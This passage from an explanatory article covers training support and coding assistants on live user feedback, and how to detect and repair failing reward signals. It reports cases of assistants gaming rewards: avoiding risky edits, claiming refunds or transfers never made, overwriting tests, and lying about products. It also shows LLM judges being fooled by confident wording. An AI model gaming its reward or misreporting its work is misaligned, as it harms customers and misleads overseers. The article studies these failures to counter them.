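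The reward could have looked good throughout. Suppose users make 100 requests, and the model edits the code each time. Sixty edits are safe, and users keep 95% of them. The other 40 are risky, and users keep half. In total, users keep 77 edits, or 77%. If the model asks a question instead of making each risky edit, the share of edits kept rises to 95%, but the number falls to 57. The questions do no harm if they lead to better edits later, but the model would be rewarded for asking them even if they never did.

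Cursor reports that live training improved Composer 1.5. In A/B tests, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency was 10.3% lower. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Fewer risky edits could improve the first two measures even if users got less done, although Cursor's change to the reward makes this less likely. Cursor also reports no comparison between versions with and without the fixes, so the gains do not show how much harm the loopholes did.

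Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live training than in simulations, because real users are trying to get things done. Each attempted hack, they add, serves as a bug report. This argument is plausible for conduct that annoys users at once, but less reassuring when the logging hides the failure, as it did when Cursor discarded the broken calls.

### How long the system waits

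A company must at some point stop waiting for a user's reaction and assign a label. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) discusses this problem in online advertising, where a purchase may come days after a click. If the purchase comes after the cut-off, the data records that the user did not buy, which the paper calls a *fake negative*. Similarly, if a chatbot user returns after the cut-off, the log records that they never came back.

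A short window favours replies that get a quick reaction. Suppose 60% of customers write back after a quick tip, and 90% of those do so within ten minutes. After a thorough line test, 80% write back, but only 30% of those do so within ten minutes, because the test takes time. Under a ten-minute rule like Meta's, the tip scores 54% and the line test scores 24%, although more customers write back after the line test.

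A company that treats a customer's return as a sign of failure can miss failures that customers report late. Suppose a support company counts a case as solved if the customer does not contact it again within seven days. Its assistant promises refunds, and 30% of them never arrive. If the assistant promises the money within three days, disappointed customers return on the fourth day and the company records the failures. If it promises the money within ten days, they return on the eleventh, and the company records every case as solved. Training on this label would favour the longer promise.

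Waiting longer also has a drawback, because a model trained only on fully settled outcomes learns from stale data, while shorter waits create more false negatives, as *MTL-MHOL* (2026) explains. The paper proposes using several waiting windows at once, so that the model can learn from an early label and then from later ones.

This trade-off is awkward for a company that retrains quickly. Cursor retrains every five hours, and its users usually react to an edit within an hour. If traffic is steady, a fifth of the responses in a five-hour log are less than an hour old when collection stops. Jackson and colleagues expect future assistants to work for hours before the user looks at the result. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, since the user will judge finished work.

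Advertising data suggests that short windows lose a lot of information but still leave a useful signal. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) analysed about 16 million ad clicks. The data available after 12 hours carried a little under half of the information about who would eventually buy, and the data available after 30 days carried nearly all of it. Yet a model trained on short-window labels ranked a buyer above a non-buyer only about two percentage points less often than one trained on the final outcomes. Short windows may do more harm when a company trains an assistant, because the assistant can influence when its users come back.

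### Which reply gets the credit

A long chat may contain ten replies but only one result, and the simplest approach is to give every reply the same credit for it. Cursor does this when it trains Composer 2 on long tasks, which the model can split into stretches linked by its own summaries. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries.

Scoring each reply by whether its chat succeeded rewards some bad replies in successful chats and penalises some good ones in failed chats. If success is recorded correctly, these errors tend to average out, because a useful reply leads to success more often than the alternatives would in the same situation, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose a better second reply raises the chance that a chat succeeds from 50% to 52%. The company needs about 5,000 chats with each version before the difference is twice its standard error.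 If it could score the reply directly and the difference were 20 percentage points, about 50 chats with each would be enough. Jackson and colleagues say that live training is noisy and needs large batches to make progress.

The company could instead credit or blame only the latest reply. This reduces the noise but introduces an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the assistant's second reply tells a customer to restart the wrong box. Four replies later, it admits that the restart has not worked and says the line may need an engineer. The customer then asks for a human. Blaming the latest reply for the escalation penalises the honest admission, not the wrong instruction. Training on this label would make such admissions rarer.

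Timing alone often cannot show which reply led to a user's action. Liang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that finds the same template in the first and third turns of a chat, before the user exports it in the fifth. They propose giving each search an identifier and storing it with every later action on the template. This would link an export to the right search even if the user exported the template in another session. Adobe had not yet added these identifiers when the paper appeared. They would be less useful for a support chat, where a customer may act on an explanation spread across several replies.

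### Users who disappear from the data

Even a company that labels every chat correctly can learn only from people who still use the assistant. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when badly served users leave and the company retrains on those who stay. In their model, the expected number of users from a group in the next round is

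next users = current users × share who stay + new users,

and the share who stay falls as the system makes more errors for that group. A smaller group contributes less training data, so the next version may serve it worse, and more of its members leave.

Suppose a broadband assistant starts with 800 customers on fibre and 200 on old copper lines. It solves 50% of each group's problems, plus half a percentage point for every 1% of the latest data that comes from that group. Customers whose problems it solves use it again, and the others never return. Each round brings 80 new fibre customers and 20 new copper customers.

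| Round | Fibre customers | Copper customers | Fibre problems solved | Copper problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 800 | 140 | 93% | 57% | 87% |
| 3 | 820 | 100 | 95% | 55% | 90% |
| 4 | 856 | 76 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| 5 | 901 | 61 | 97% | 53% | 94% |
| 6 | 952 | 52 | 97% | 53% | 95% |

By round 6, the company has about as many customers as it started with, and its solve rate has risen by 11 points. But it has lost three-quarters of its copper customers and solves fewer of the remaining ones' problems. With the original mix of customers, the solve rate would be 88%, so about seven of the 11 points come from the shrinking share of copper customers in the data.

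Disparities can develop even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size that a simple classifier served equally well at first. Chance differences left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data.

This happens only if improving the system for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other. There was such a conflict in the classifier because it had to draw one boundary for both groups. A large language model can give fibre and copper customers different advice, so a direct conflict is less likely, but the model could still have too little data to learn the faults of copper lines.

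Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a study with people, using simple autocomplete systems built from tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets from one of the two groups, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used 1,000 of these responses to simulate repeated retraining. With ordinary training, about 70% of users assigned the African-American English tweets would have stayed, compared with 85% under a method that gives more weight to the users the system serves worst. The evidence for dropout is indirect, because people only said whether they would continue, and the tweets they retyped were not their own.

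The method does not require data on which users belong to which group. It gives no weight to users whose errors are below a threshold and increasing weight to larger errors. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that malicious or very noisy data can look like a badly served minority, so the method may give it too much weight. The method also cannot give weight to people who have already left, unless similar users remain.

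Recent evidence from assistants supports the first step of this process, that a disappointing answer can make people leave. Kireyev compared nearly identical messages that the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. The data covered 15 models, some of them in two collections of conversations, and gave 13 reasonably precise estimates. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though one leaned towards more messages after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to users trying the same request again.

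These results come from potentially sensitive requests, some of which the models were right to refuse, and show only whether the user continued the same conversation. Kireyev also cites Li and colleagues (2020), who found that about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single error that stalled a chatbot conversation, and 90% followed three or fewer. This does not show that the errors drove people away, since many users who stayed may have met just as many. No known published study has followed an assistant's users through several rounds of retraining to see whether the people it served badly disappeared from its data and whether later versions served similar people worse.

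## How to detect that the signal has failed

When the reward rises after each round of training, the assistant may be solving more problems, or the signal may have stopped tracking whether problems are solved. The broadband company can tell which only from evidence that did not go into the reward. The most direct evidence is what happened to individual customers. Other checks are quicker and cheaper, but can only suggest that something has gone wrong.

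### Auditing apparent successes

The company draws a random sample of conversations logged as successes and checks whether each customer's problem was solved, for example by testing the line or phoning the customer. It then compares the share of unsolved cases with the share in earlier samples.

Suppose auditors check 400 conversations and find 84 unsolved cases, or 21%. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2 points here. The 95% interval is about two standard errors on either side, from 17% to 25%. An audit of this size would easily detect a rise from 21% to 47%, the gap between the two assistants compared earlier. Smaller changes need larger samples, because two audits of 400 can differ by 5 or 6 points by chance. To detect a rise from 21% to 24%, the company would need about 1,550 conversations in each audit.

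Inconsistent auditors can hide a change. At Meta, Nie and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy before and after training. It stayed at 59% when judged against single annotators' choices, but rose from 67% to 71% on cases where three annotators agreed. Auditors should find it easier to agree on whether a connection works than on which reply is more engaging, but a company should still have two people judge some of the same cases.

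Auditors also need to see what the customer saw. *CARE* (2026) describes a real support conversation in which a customer said they meant a different order. The assistant acknowledged this in its text, but the confirmation card that followed still showed the old order. The customer confirmed the card, the assistant never checked the right order, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a human. An auditor who read only the text could have missed the mistake.

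Public results from such audits are scarce. In a reply to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a user of Intercom's Fin said that audits at a business with about 2,000 conversations a month typically found only a handful of false resolutions. The user blamed most of these on customers who had not followed good advice, but those customers still had their problems. The user did not say how many conversations the auditors had read.

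Random audits often miss rare harms. If auditors find no case of a particular harm in a random sample of 400 conversations, it could still affect up to about 0.75% of all conversations, or 7,500 in a million.

### Checking claims against the records

If an assistant says it has issued a refund, the billing system should have a record of it. Software can check every such claim against the records and flag the conversations in which nothing changed. Each mismatch needs correcting, and if the share of mismatches rises, the training may be rewarding false claims.

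*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared assistants' claims with outcomes in 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, the simulation that checks the company's database at the end of each conversation. Eight models failed 1,730 tasks. In 45–48% of the airline and retail failures, the assistant's last message claimed an action that had not happened, which Advani calls a *false success*. Across all tasks, false successes made up 13–79% of failures, depending on the model.

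In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, only 3% of failures were false successes. This may mean that independent checks discourage false claims, but only this set of tasks allowed them, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

Counting the assistant's actions can also expose empty claims. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, one customer returning boots complained that the assistant kept saying it would pull up the account, which it had never done. That model made no tool calls in 660 of its 1,452 support conversations (45.5%). No other model with comparable records had more than nine such conversations. Tools ran only when the model wrote a marker in a set format, so it may simply have failed to use that format.

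Record checks do not work for advice, because telling a customer to restart a router changes no record. The expected result can also be wrong. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The assistant correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The automatic checker marked this as a failure because its reference answer, $1,628, included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

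### When another model reads the conversations

Reading hundreds of conversations is slow, so a company may use another language model to judge them. Advani tested how well five models, with several prompts each, could tell false successes from real ones. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64. Judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the assistant had finished the task. A simple statistical detector based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

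Advani also reports that if reviewers read the most suspicious 10% of conversations, they would find 72% of the false successes with the detector but only 13% with the best judge. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test cases but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have fitted only about 22% of the false successes in its test cases into its top 10%. The detector is still better by the first measure, but half the conversations it flagged were false alarms. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need some checked examples from its own conversations.

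A judge that is easily misled by confident wording is especially risky for monitoring an assistant in training. Suppose the judge catches 60% of unsolved cases and wrongly flags 10% of solved ones. If unsolved cases rise from 21% to 47%, the share it flags rises from about 21% to 34%, which is half the true increase. But if training has also made the assistant sound more certain, the judge may catch only 30% of the unsolved cases. It will then flag about 19% of all cases, and the assistant will appear to have improved slightly.

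### Passes that should not count

The right change in the database does not guarantee that the assistant treated the customer properly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined successes by three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They kept a success only if the assistant had also

- followed the company's policy,
- described that policy correctly,
- reported data accurately,
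- done what it said it had done,
- respected the customer's wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and the type of task. The stricter count also changed which model looked better on retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 originally scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%, but under the stricter count they scored 16% and 27%.

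GPT-5 judged all six conditions and was also one of the models tested, and it scored best. People then checked all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected and agreed with about 94–95% of these rejections for each model. This is good evidence that the rejections were sound, but it does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed, including its own. The count also gives a small misstatement of policy the same weight as a forbidden refund.

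In *MEMCOMPOSER*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a store of past support conversations for assistants to learn from. To keep misleading successes from entering it unmarked, they had a language model review the conversations that τ²-bench had passed and sort them into three groups that take account of how serious an error is.

| Category | What it means | Broadband example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pass | The assistant did what the task needed, without a critical error | It books an engineer and gives the right date |
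| Passive pass | The task required no change to the records, and the assistant made none | It rightly leaves a valid charge on the bill |
| Fake pass | The outcome matched the target, but the assistant made a critical error | It books the engineer but wrongly says the visit is free |

Critical errors include claiming an action the assistant did not take, acting on the wrong record and making a false statement to the customer. Another is the *fake transfer*, in which the assistant says it is passing the customer to a human but never does. A failed tool call that the assistant then corrects counts as a minor error.

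Fake passes made up 2.8% to 19% of the stored conversations, or 7% to 50% of the stored passes. Xie and colleagues kept at most two conversations per task, so these figures are not overall failure rates. Each model also reviewed its own work, although it had the reference solution and some automatic checks.

An assistant that never changes a record can pass many of these tasks without being useful, so a company should count these passive passes separately. If training makes the assistant less willing to act, its passive passes may hold steady while its genuine passes fall.

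### Linking customers who come back

A customer who reads the assistant's advice, finds that it does not work and phones the next day has supplied good evidence of a failure. The company will miss it if the chat and phone systems keep separate records. In a reply to evidueMaker, the forum user tomwe explained how to connect them:

1. Export the conversations counted as resolved, with the customer's details and the time of each resolution.
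2. Export contacts from every other channel, and put email addresses and phone numbers into the same format.
3. Match the records by customer. Flag anyone who made contact within 72 hours of a resolution, then repeat this with seven days.
4. Read a sample of the flagged contacts and label each one as the same problem or a new one.

Some customers who return have a new problem, so the recontact rate counts only those who return about the same one. If 12% of customers return within seven days and half of the sampled contacts are about new problems, the recontact rate is 6%. A rise in this rate is a warning sign. If only the seven-day rate rises, customers may be discovering failures later, as they would if the assistant promised refunds that never arrived.

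The recontact rate misses customers who give up for good. Suppose 21% of apparent successes are unsolved and 30% of those customers return within seven days. The recontact rate is then 6.3%. If unsolved cases rise to 47% and the same proportion return, the rate rises to 14.1% and the company notices. But if the new assistant has discouraged customers so much that only 10% return, the rate falls to 4.7%. A falling recontact rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless audits also show that more cases are being solved.

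### Asking customers later

A company can also write to customers a few days after the chat and ask whether the problem is solved. Unlike a rating at the end of the chat, this gives them time to try the advice or notice that a refund is missing. A rise in the share who say no is a warning sign that the signal has failed.

The main difficulty with customer ratings is that few people give them. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, studied 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform that used Intercom. Customers rated only 5.55% of the conversations. Of those ratings, 91% were a 4 or 5 out of 5, but they cannot show how the other customers felt.

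Suppose 210 of 1,000 customers still have their problem. If 3% of them answer the survey, compared with 6% of the rest, the company will get about six answers from the first group and 47 from the second. Unsolved cases will then make up about 12% of the answers, although they are 21% of all cases. Surveying more people in the same way will make the 12% estimate more precise but won't correct the bias.

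It is better to survey a small random sample of customers and follow up persistently. If the company contacts 400 customers, and 67 of the 320 who answer still have the problem, the true share among the 400 must be between 17% and 37%, whatever the other 80 would have said. If only 5% answered, the range would be 95 percentage points wide. The company can narrow the range further by phoning a random selection of those who didn't reply.

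Potteiger, who works for a company that sells conversation analysis, had GPT-5.4 estimate each customer's satisfaction from the text. The estimates tracked ratings better than the customer's tone did, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.36. But they identified only 31% of the conversations that customers rated 3 or lower, and only about half of the conversations they flagged had ratings that low. One customer left the lowest rating and the comment "I gave up" after a conversation that the software had classed as neutral in tone. Estimates like these can help a company choose conversations to read, but they cannot replace missing ratings.

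### Measures that move apart

Audits and surveys take days or weeks. In the meantime, a company can watch for measures that used to rise and fall together but no longer do. Training raises the measure it rewards, and if the improvement is real, related measures should usually improve too.

| Trained measure improves | Another measure does not | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer transfers | More customers return about the same problem | Whether the assistant keeps cases it cannot solve |
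| More assumed resolutions | Confirmed resolutions stay flat | Whether more customers are giving up |
| Longer conversations | Users come back less often | Whether the assistant is delaying people who want to leave |
| A larger share of edits kept | The assistant makes fewer edits | Whether it is avoiding difficult work |

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that, in simulated complaints, weaker assistants tended to lose the customer early, before making much progress. But some assistants kept the customer talking for many turns without moving towards a solution. Conversation length would therefore help identify the weakest assistants, but not which of the others solve problems.

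Two measures that share an error can rise together. If a company counts silence as success, customers who give up will raise both its resolution rate and its containment rate.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

The company can also track what the assistant does, such as how often it asks a question, refuses a request, transfers a customer or says goodbye. This is how Cursor's engineers discovered that their model was avoiding risky edits. With so much data, small changes show up quickly. If 1% of messages contain a farewell and messages are independent, the standard error in a sample of 100,000 is about 0.03 percentage points, so a rise to 1.2% would be obvious.

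A change in behaviour is a reason to look more closely, not proof of harm. At Meta, emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12 of the character chatbots. Version 12 was a failure, but version 11 produced one of the largest rises in engagement.

The reward may not be the only cause. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the training conversations.

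Meta's engineers also look for warning signs before training by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring replies for features such as length, emojis and stock phrases. If the high-scoring replies contain far more farewells, training will probably produce more farewells. This method only works for features that somebody has thought to count.

### Two reward models and version 12

A second reward model can provide a warning that doesn't depend on choosing the right feature. Meta used two reward models, one trained on conversations with real users and the other on conversations with staff and contractors. Each estimated the new version's *win rate*, which is how often its reply was better than the previous version's reply to the same message. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

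Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on the user-traffic model, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. On the internal-traffic model its win rate was 43.7%, so the old version won more often. In the A/B test, breadth of engagement rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. Their description is ambiguous, and the two win rates may instead come from two sets of test conversations. In either case, the apparent improvement did not carry over from one kind of traffic to the other.

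Meta then capped win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a wide gap between the two rates as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. The episode is good evidence that an unusually high score can be a bad sign, but weak evidence for those exact numbers, because only one of the eight versions released after launch had failed. The cap also applies to each version separately, so a series of versions that each win 60% of comparisons could still drift a long way from the first.

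Two reward models can also disagree because one is out of date. Meta took a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 and tested it on choices that live annotators made in later batches. It picked the reply the annotators preferred only 50–51% of the time, no better than chance. A company that uses an old reward model as a second opinion will get false alarms.

Agreement between Meta's two models does not prove safety, because both predicted which replies people would find engaging. A support company would learn more by training one reward model on customers' thanks and another on audited outcomes. If a new version of the assistant scored higher on the first and lower on the second, it would probably be earning thanks without solving problems.

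### What an A/B test can confirm

An A/B test can show that a new version caused a change in whatever the company measures. Meta's version 12 failed its test because the company measured real engagement as well as the reward model's prediction of it. But if a company measures the signal it trained on, a successful test may only confirm that training raised the signal. OpenAI's test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update had this weakness.

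The measures used to judge a test can improve even when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

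Queries per user equal sessions per user multiplied by queries per session. If people have 10 sessions a month with two queries each, they make 20 queries. If a bug worsens the results and raises this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. It falls below 20 only once people cut back to nine sessions, which may take longer than the test lasts. HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments* gives sessions per user as Bing's guiding metric, which the bug would not have directly improved. A support company could not simply copy that metric, since customers may return more often because their routers keep failing.

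It could instead audit a random sample from each arm of the test. The samples should be drawn from all conversations, not just those counted as successes, because the signal may count more failures as successes for one version than for the other. With 400 cases from each arm and a solve rate of about 60%, auditors could detect a difference of around 7 percentage points.

### Long-running holdout groups

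A series of good test results can hide a slow decline. Suppose the true solve rate starts at 60% and each release lowers it by half a point. To detect the drop from a single release, the company would need to audit about 77,000 cases per arm. After ten releases the rate has fallen by 5 points, and auditing about 780 cases per arm would be enough to detect the decline. However, the company can only run this comparison if some customers still have the original assistant.

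A company can compare old and new versions of an assistant by keeping a *holdout group*. It randomly assigns a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, to stay on an old version for several months while everyone else receives the new ones. It then compares the two groups' audited outcomes, survey responses and the share of customers who have left. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to each group. If it includes only people who still use the assistant, a version that drives away dissatisfied customers will look better than it is.

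A holdout can also separate the effect of new models from that of other changes over the same period. Nie and colleagues report that engagement with Meta's chatbots grew strongly over nine months, but caution that the new models did not cause all of the growth. Keeping a group of users on the launch version throughout would have shown how much the new models contributed.

Customers in the holdout miss real improvements. A company would still have to give them security and safety fixes, so the old version would not stay exactly the same. It should also choose new people for the holdout from time to time, because customers who have had a poor assistant for months may behave differently even after it improves.

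### Harm that averages hide

All these methods can miss serious harm to a small group if the company looks only at averages. Suppose a new version raises the solve rate from 60% to 62% for 98% of customers and lowers it from 60% to 10% for the other 2%. The overall rate still rises by about one point. A random audit of 400 conversations would include only about eight from the small group, too few to measure its solve rate precisely.

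The company can draw a separate sample from each group. With 100 cases from a small group, a solve rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a fall to 10% would be unmistakable. But checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If the company tests 20 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The company should therefore take a second sample from any group with a bad result before drawing a conclusion.

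Language is an obvious way to divide users. Meta found that its chatbots sometimes answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. On a deliberately difficult test set, this happened 75% of the time, and engineers reduced the rate to 1.5% with new training data. The reward model had scored English replies to Hindi messages higher than Hindi ones, so its scores would not have revealed the problem.

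Groups can also behave differently. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) looked separately at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the assistant to break the company's rules. An assistant can score well on the whole benchmark and still give in to such customers, so it would do worse at a company where they are common.

The hardest groups to check are those nobody has identified. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model used background details to recognise the 2% of users who would reward harmful advice. Engineers can look for this by sending the assistant the same request many times with different invented backgrounds and comparing the answers. They should also draw some survey participants from the full customer list, including former customers, because the people the assistant served worst may no longer appear in its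 logs.

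## How to change the reward and limit the training

Once an audit shows that a signal no longer reflects whether problems were solved, the broadband company can change its labels, how it turns them into a reward, or how far it trains on that reward. None of these changes is reliable enough to use alone.

### Leaving unclear departures unlabelled

When a customer writes "ok, trying that" and stops replying, the company can treat the result as missing rather than as a success or failure. This keeps many false successes out of the training data but leaves fewer examples. Kongsilp's most cautious method of interpreting users' reactions did this, and the models trained with it got worse over two months.

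Leaving out silent chats also doesn't remove the reward for silence. The earlier assistants A and B solve 60% and 50% of cases. Suppose 30% of customers with solved problems say so. For every 100 customers, A then gets 18 confirmations and 24 requests for more help, while B gets 15 confirmations and 5 requests. If the company counts only these customers, A's success rate is 43% and B's is 75%. B still looks better because fewer of its failures lead to a request for more help.

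The company can correct this by checking a random tenth of the silent chats and counting each checked chat ten times. On average, the estimates then return to 60% and 50%. The checks cost money, and the labels become noisier because one unusual chat now counts as ten.

Dropping bad examples can fail even when the company identifies them perfectly. In an experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a coding model could overwrite the tests that scored its work. The researchers removed every response that overwrote the tests without correctly solving the problem. Reward hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Responses that overwrote the tests and solved the problem stayed in the data, and removing the others did not penalize the model for overwriting.

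### Waiting for the outcome

A customer's verdict is more informative after they have seen the result. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated shopping chatbot. The shopper needed a particular feature, such as an 8K television screen, and the chatbot was their only source of information about three products. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, with the full score for the cheapest.

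In one version, a model playing a shopper rated a chatbot's advice straight after the conversation. Training raised the ratings, but the shopper's true score fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to say that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't. In another version, the shopper learned something about the purchase before rating the advice. The ratings and the true score then both rose, and the true score ended above zero. In a study with human participants, this second chatbot also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

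An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can change by lying, even though it cannot change the television's screen.

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. A support company could do the same by telling a simulated customer that the router light is still red and asking for a rating. But *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that the simulated ones stay too engaged, especially when they represent people who don't buy. A simulation of support chats might therefore underestimate how often customers give up.

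Waiting for real outcomes slows retraining, and an assistant can still get around a fixed wait by promising a refund for a date after the wait ends. The company can prevent this by starting the wait on the promised date.

### Verified results, and how many labels are enough

Billing records and line tests can supply labels without relying on the customer's judgment. These checks also produce errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of how such errors affect training and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if errors depend on what the model writes, it can learn to trigger them.

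J is the chance that a check passes a good reply minus the chance that it passes a bad one. If errors are random, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two replies appears as 10 × J points. With J at 0.5, the company needs about four times as many labels to see the difference equally clearly. A company that can verify 1,000 chats a day might instead be able to give 20,000 chats rough labels with a J of 0.5. Those labels would be worth about 5,000 verified ones, so they are the better choice if their errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a lower J slows learning, that learning stops when J is zero, and that training makes the model worse when J is negative. Its coding experiments reproduced the turning point at zero.

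Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and deliberately corrupted its test results. When they reversed the results for a whole group of answers to the same problem 20% of the time, the final score stayed within a point of the 89% achieved with correct results, although the margin of error allows a loss of nearly three points. Reversing the results of individual answers did more damage, lowering the best score from 90% to about 86% at a rate of only 10%. Errors in user labels usually affect individual replies, so the second result is the better guide for a support company.

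Errors in the reward are much worse when the model can trigger them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, even if the answer was wrong. The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of its arithmetic problems on the first try, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker.

Counting silence as success produces errors of this second kind. J is 0.6 for assistant A but only 0.1 for assistant B, whose customers rarely complain when their problems go unsolved. An assistant can therefore make the label less informative by discouraging complaints, and collecting more of these labels would not help. Kongsilp advises trusting users' verdicts only when they could check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist.

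Verified outcomes still confirm only what the check measures. A line test can pass while the customer's Wi-Fi is broken. A company that trains only on cases it can check may also neglect the others.

### Separate prices for wrong answers and needless transfers

The company can deduct 10 points for a wrong answer, 2 for a transfer when the assistant could have solved the problem, and nothing for a correct answer or a necessary transfer. A containment rate, by contrast, penalises every transfer. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, it loses an average of 10(1 − p) points by answering and 2p by transferring, so it should transfer when p is below 10/12, or about 83%. In general, the threshold is c_w/(c_w + c_n), where c_w and c_n are the penalties for a wrong answer and a needless transfer.

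Unlike the earlier escalation rule, this one doesn't discourage transfers that the assistant was right to make. However, somebody must decide which transfers were needless. The employee who takes over could record whether the transfer was needed, but may misjudge what the assistant could have done.

The company must also allow for the errors it misses. If it finds one wrong answer in five, it can deduct 50 points for each one it finds, which averages 10 points per wrong answer. This correction fails if the assistant learns to make its errors harder to find. If the company then finds only one in ten, the average penalty falls to 5 points.

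*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed support agent whose training included a rule against needless transfers to a human. A transfer earned no reward unless the customer had asked for one or the case appeared to need no information from the company's documents or customer records. The paper does not test this rule separately, so its contribution is unknown.

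### Weights and vetoes

Combining several signals makes it harder for an assistant to score well through an error in just one of them. But if the company adds the signals together, a large gain on one can offset a loss on another. For example, customer approval might have a weight of 0.6 and accuracy 0.4, with accurate replies scoring 1 for accuracy and inaccurate ones 0. A veto instead sets the reward to zero for an inaccurate reply and otherwise makes it equal to approval.

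| Reply | Approval | Accuracy | Weighted sum | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely says it has repaired the line | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Kindly admits it cannot find the fault | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| Curtly admits it cannot find the fault | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.1 |

With the weighted sum, the false claim ranks first because its extra approval adds more to its score than its lower accuracy takes away. With the veto, it ranks last, and the kinder of the honest replies ranks first because it gets more approval. Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.5 would also put the kind, honest reply first, but only because approval cannot exceed 1. If the company rewarded minutes spent in the chat, which have no upper limit, no fixed weight on accuracy would always be enough to keep a false claim from ranking first.

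*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides evidence that adding scores together can cause this kind of trade-off. Researchers trained a small model to give medical advice, using a long checklist and a weighted sum. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether it stated an urgent referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

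The researchers then grouped the same checklist items so that a group counted only if the answer met every item in it. The doctors' score rose to 34.9. Changing the weights left it at 25.3, and making answers 42% shorter left it at 27.1. This is good evidence that the method of combining scores matters, but weaker evidence for an all-or-nothing rule, because giving each group partial credit worked about as well. Every version remained well below the untrained model's 54.1.

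A strict veto can leave a model too little to learn from. When the researchers merged all the groups into one, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets they compared, so those sets could not teach the model to prefer better answers.

One form of veto, used in *CARE*, multiplies the reward by a pass or fail score for each hard rule, so a single violation reduces it to zero. *Safe RLHF* instead maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). But an assistant can meet an average limit of harmful advice in 2% of chats while harming the same 2% of customers every time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns, however, that enforcing a limit on every response makes training brittle, because the worst violations dominate it.

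A veto depends on the accuracy of the judge that applies it, and the filter that Williams and colleagues used often missed their booking assistant's attempts to talk customers out of booking. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do, which helped in some settings but did not add to the benefit of their more fine-grained filter.

### Rewarding supported claims
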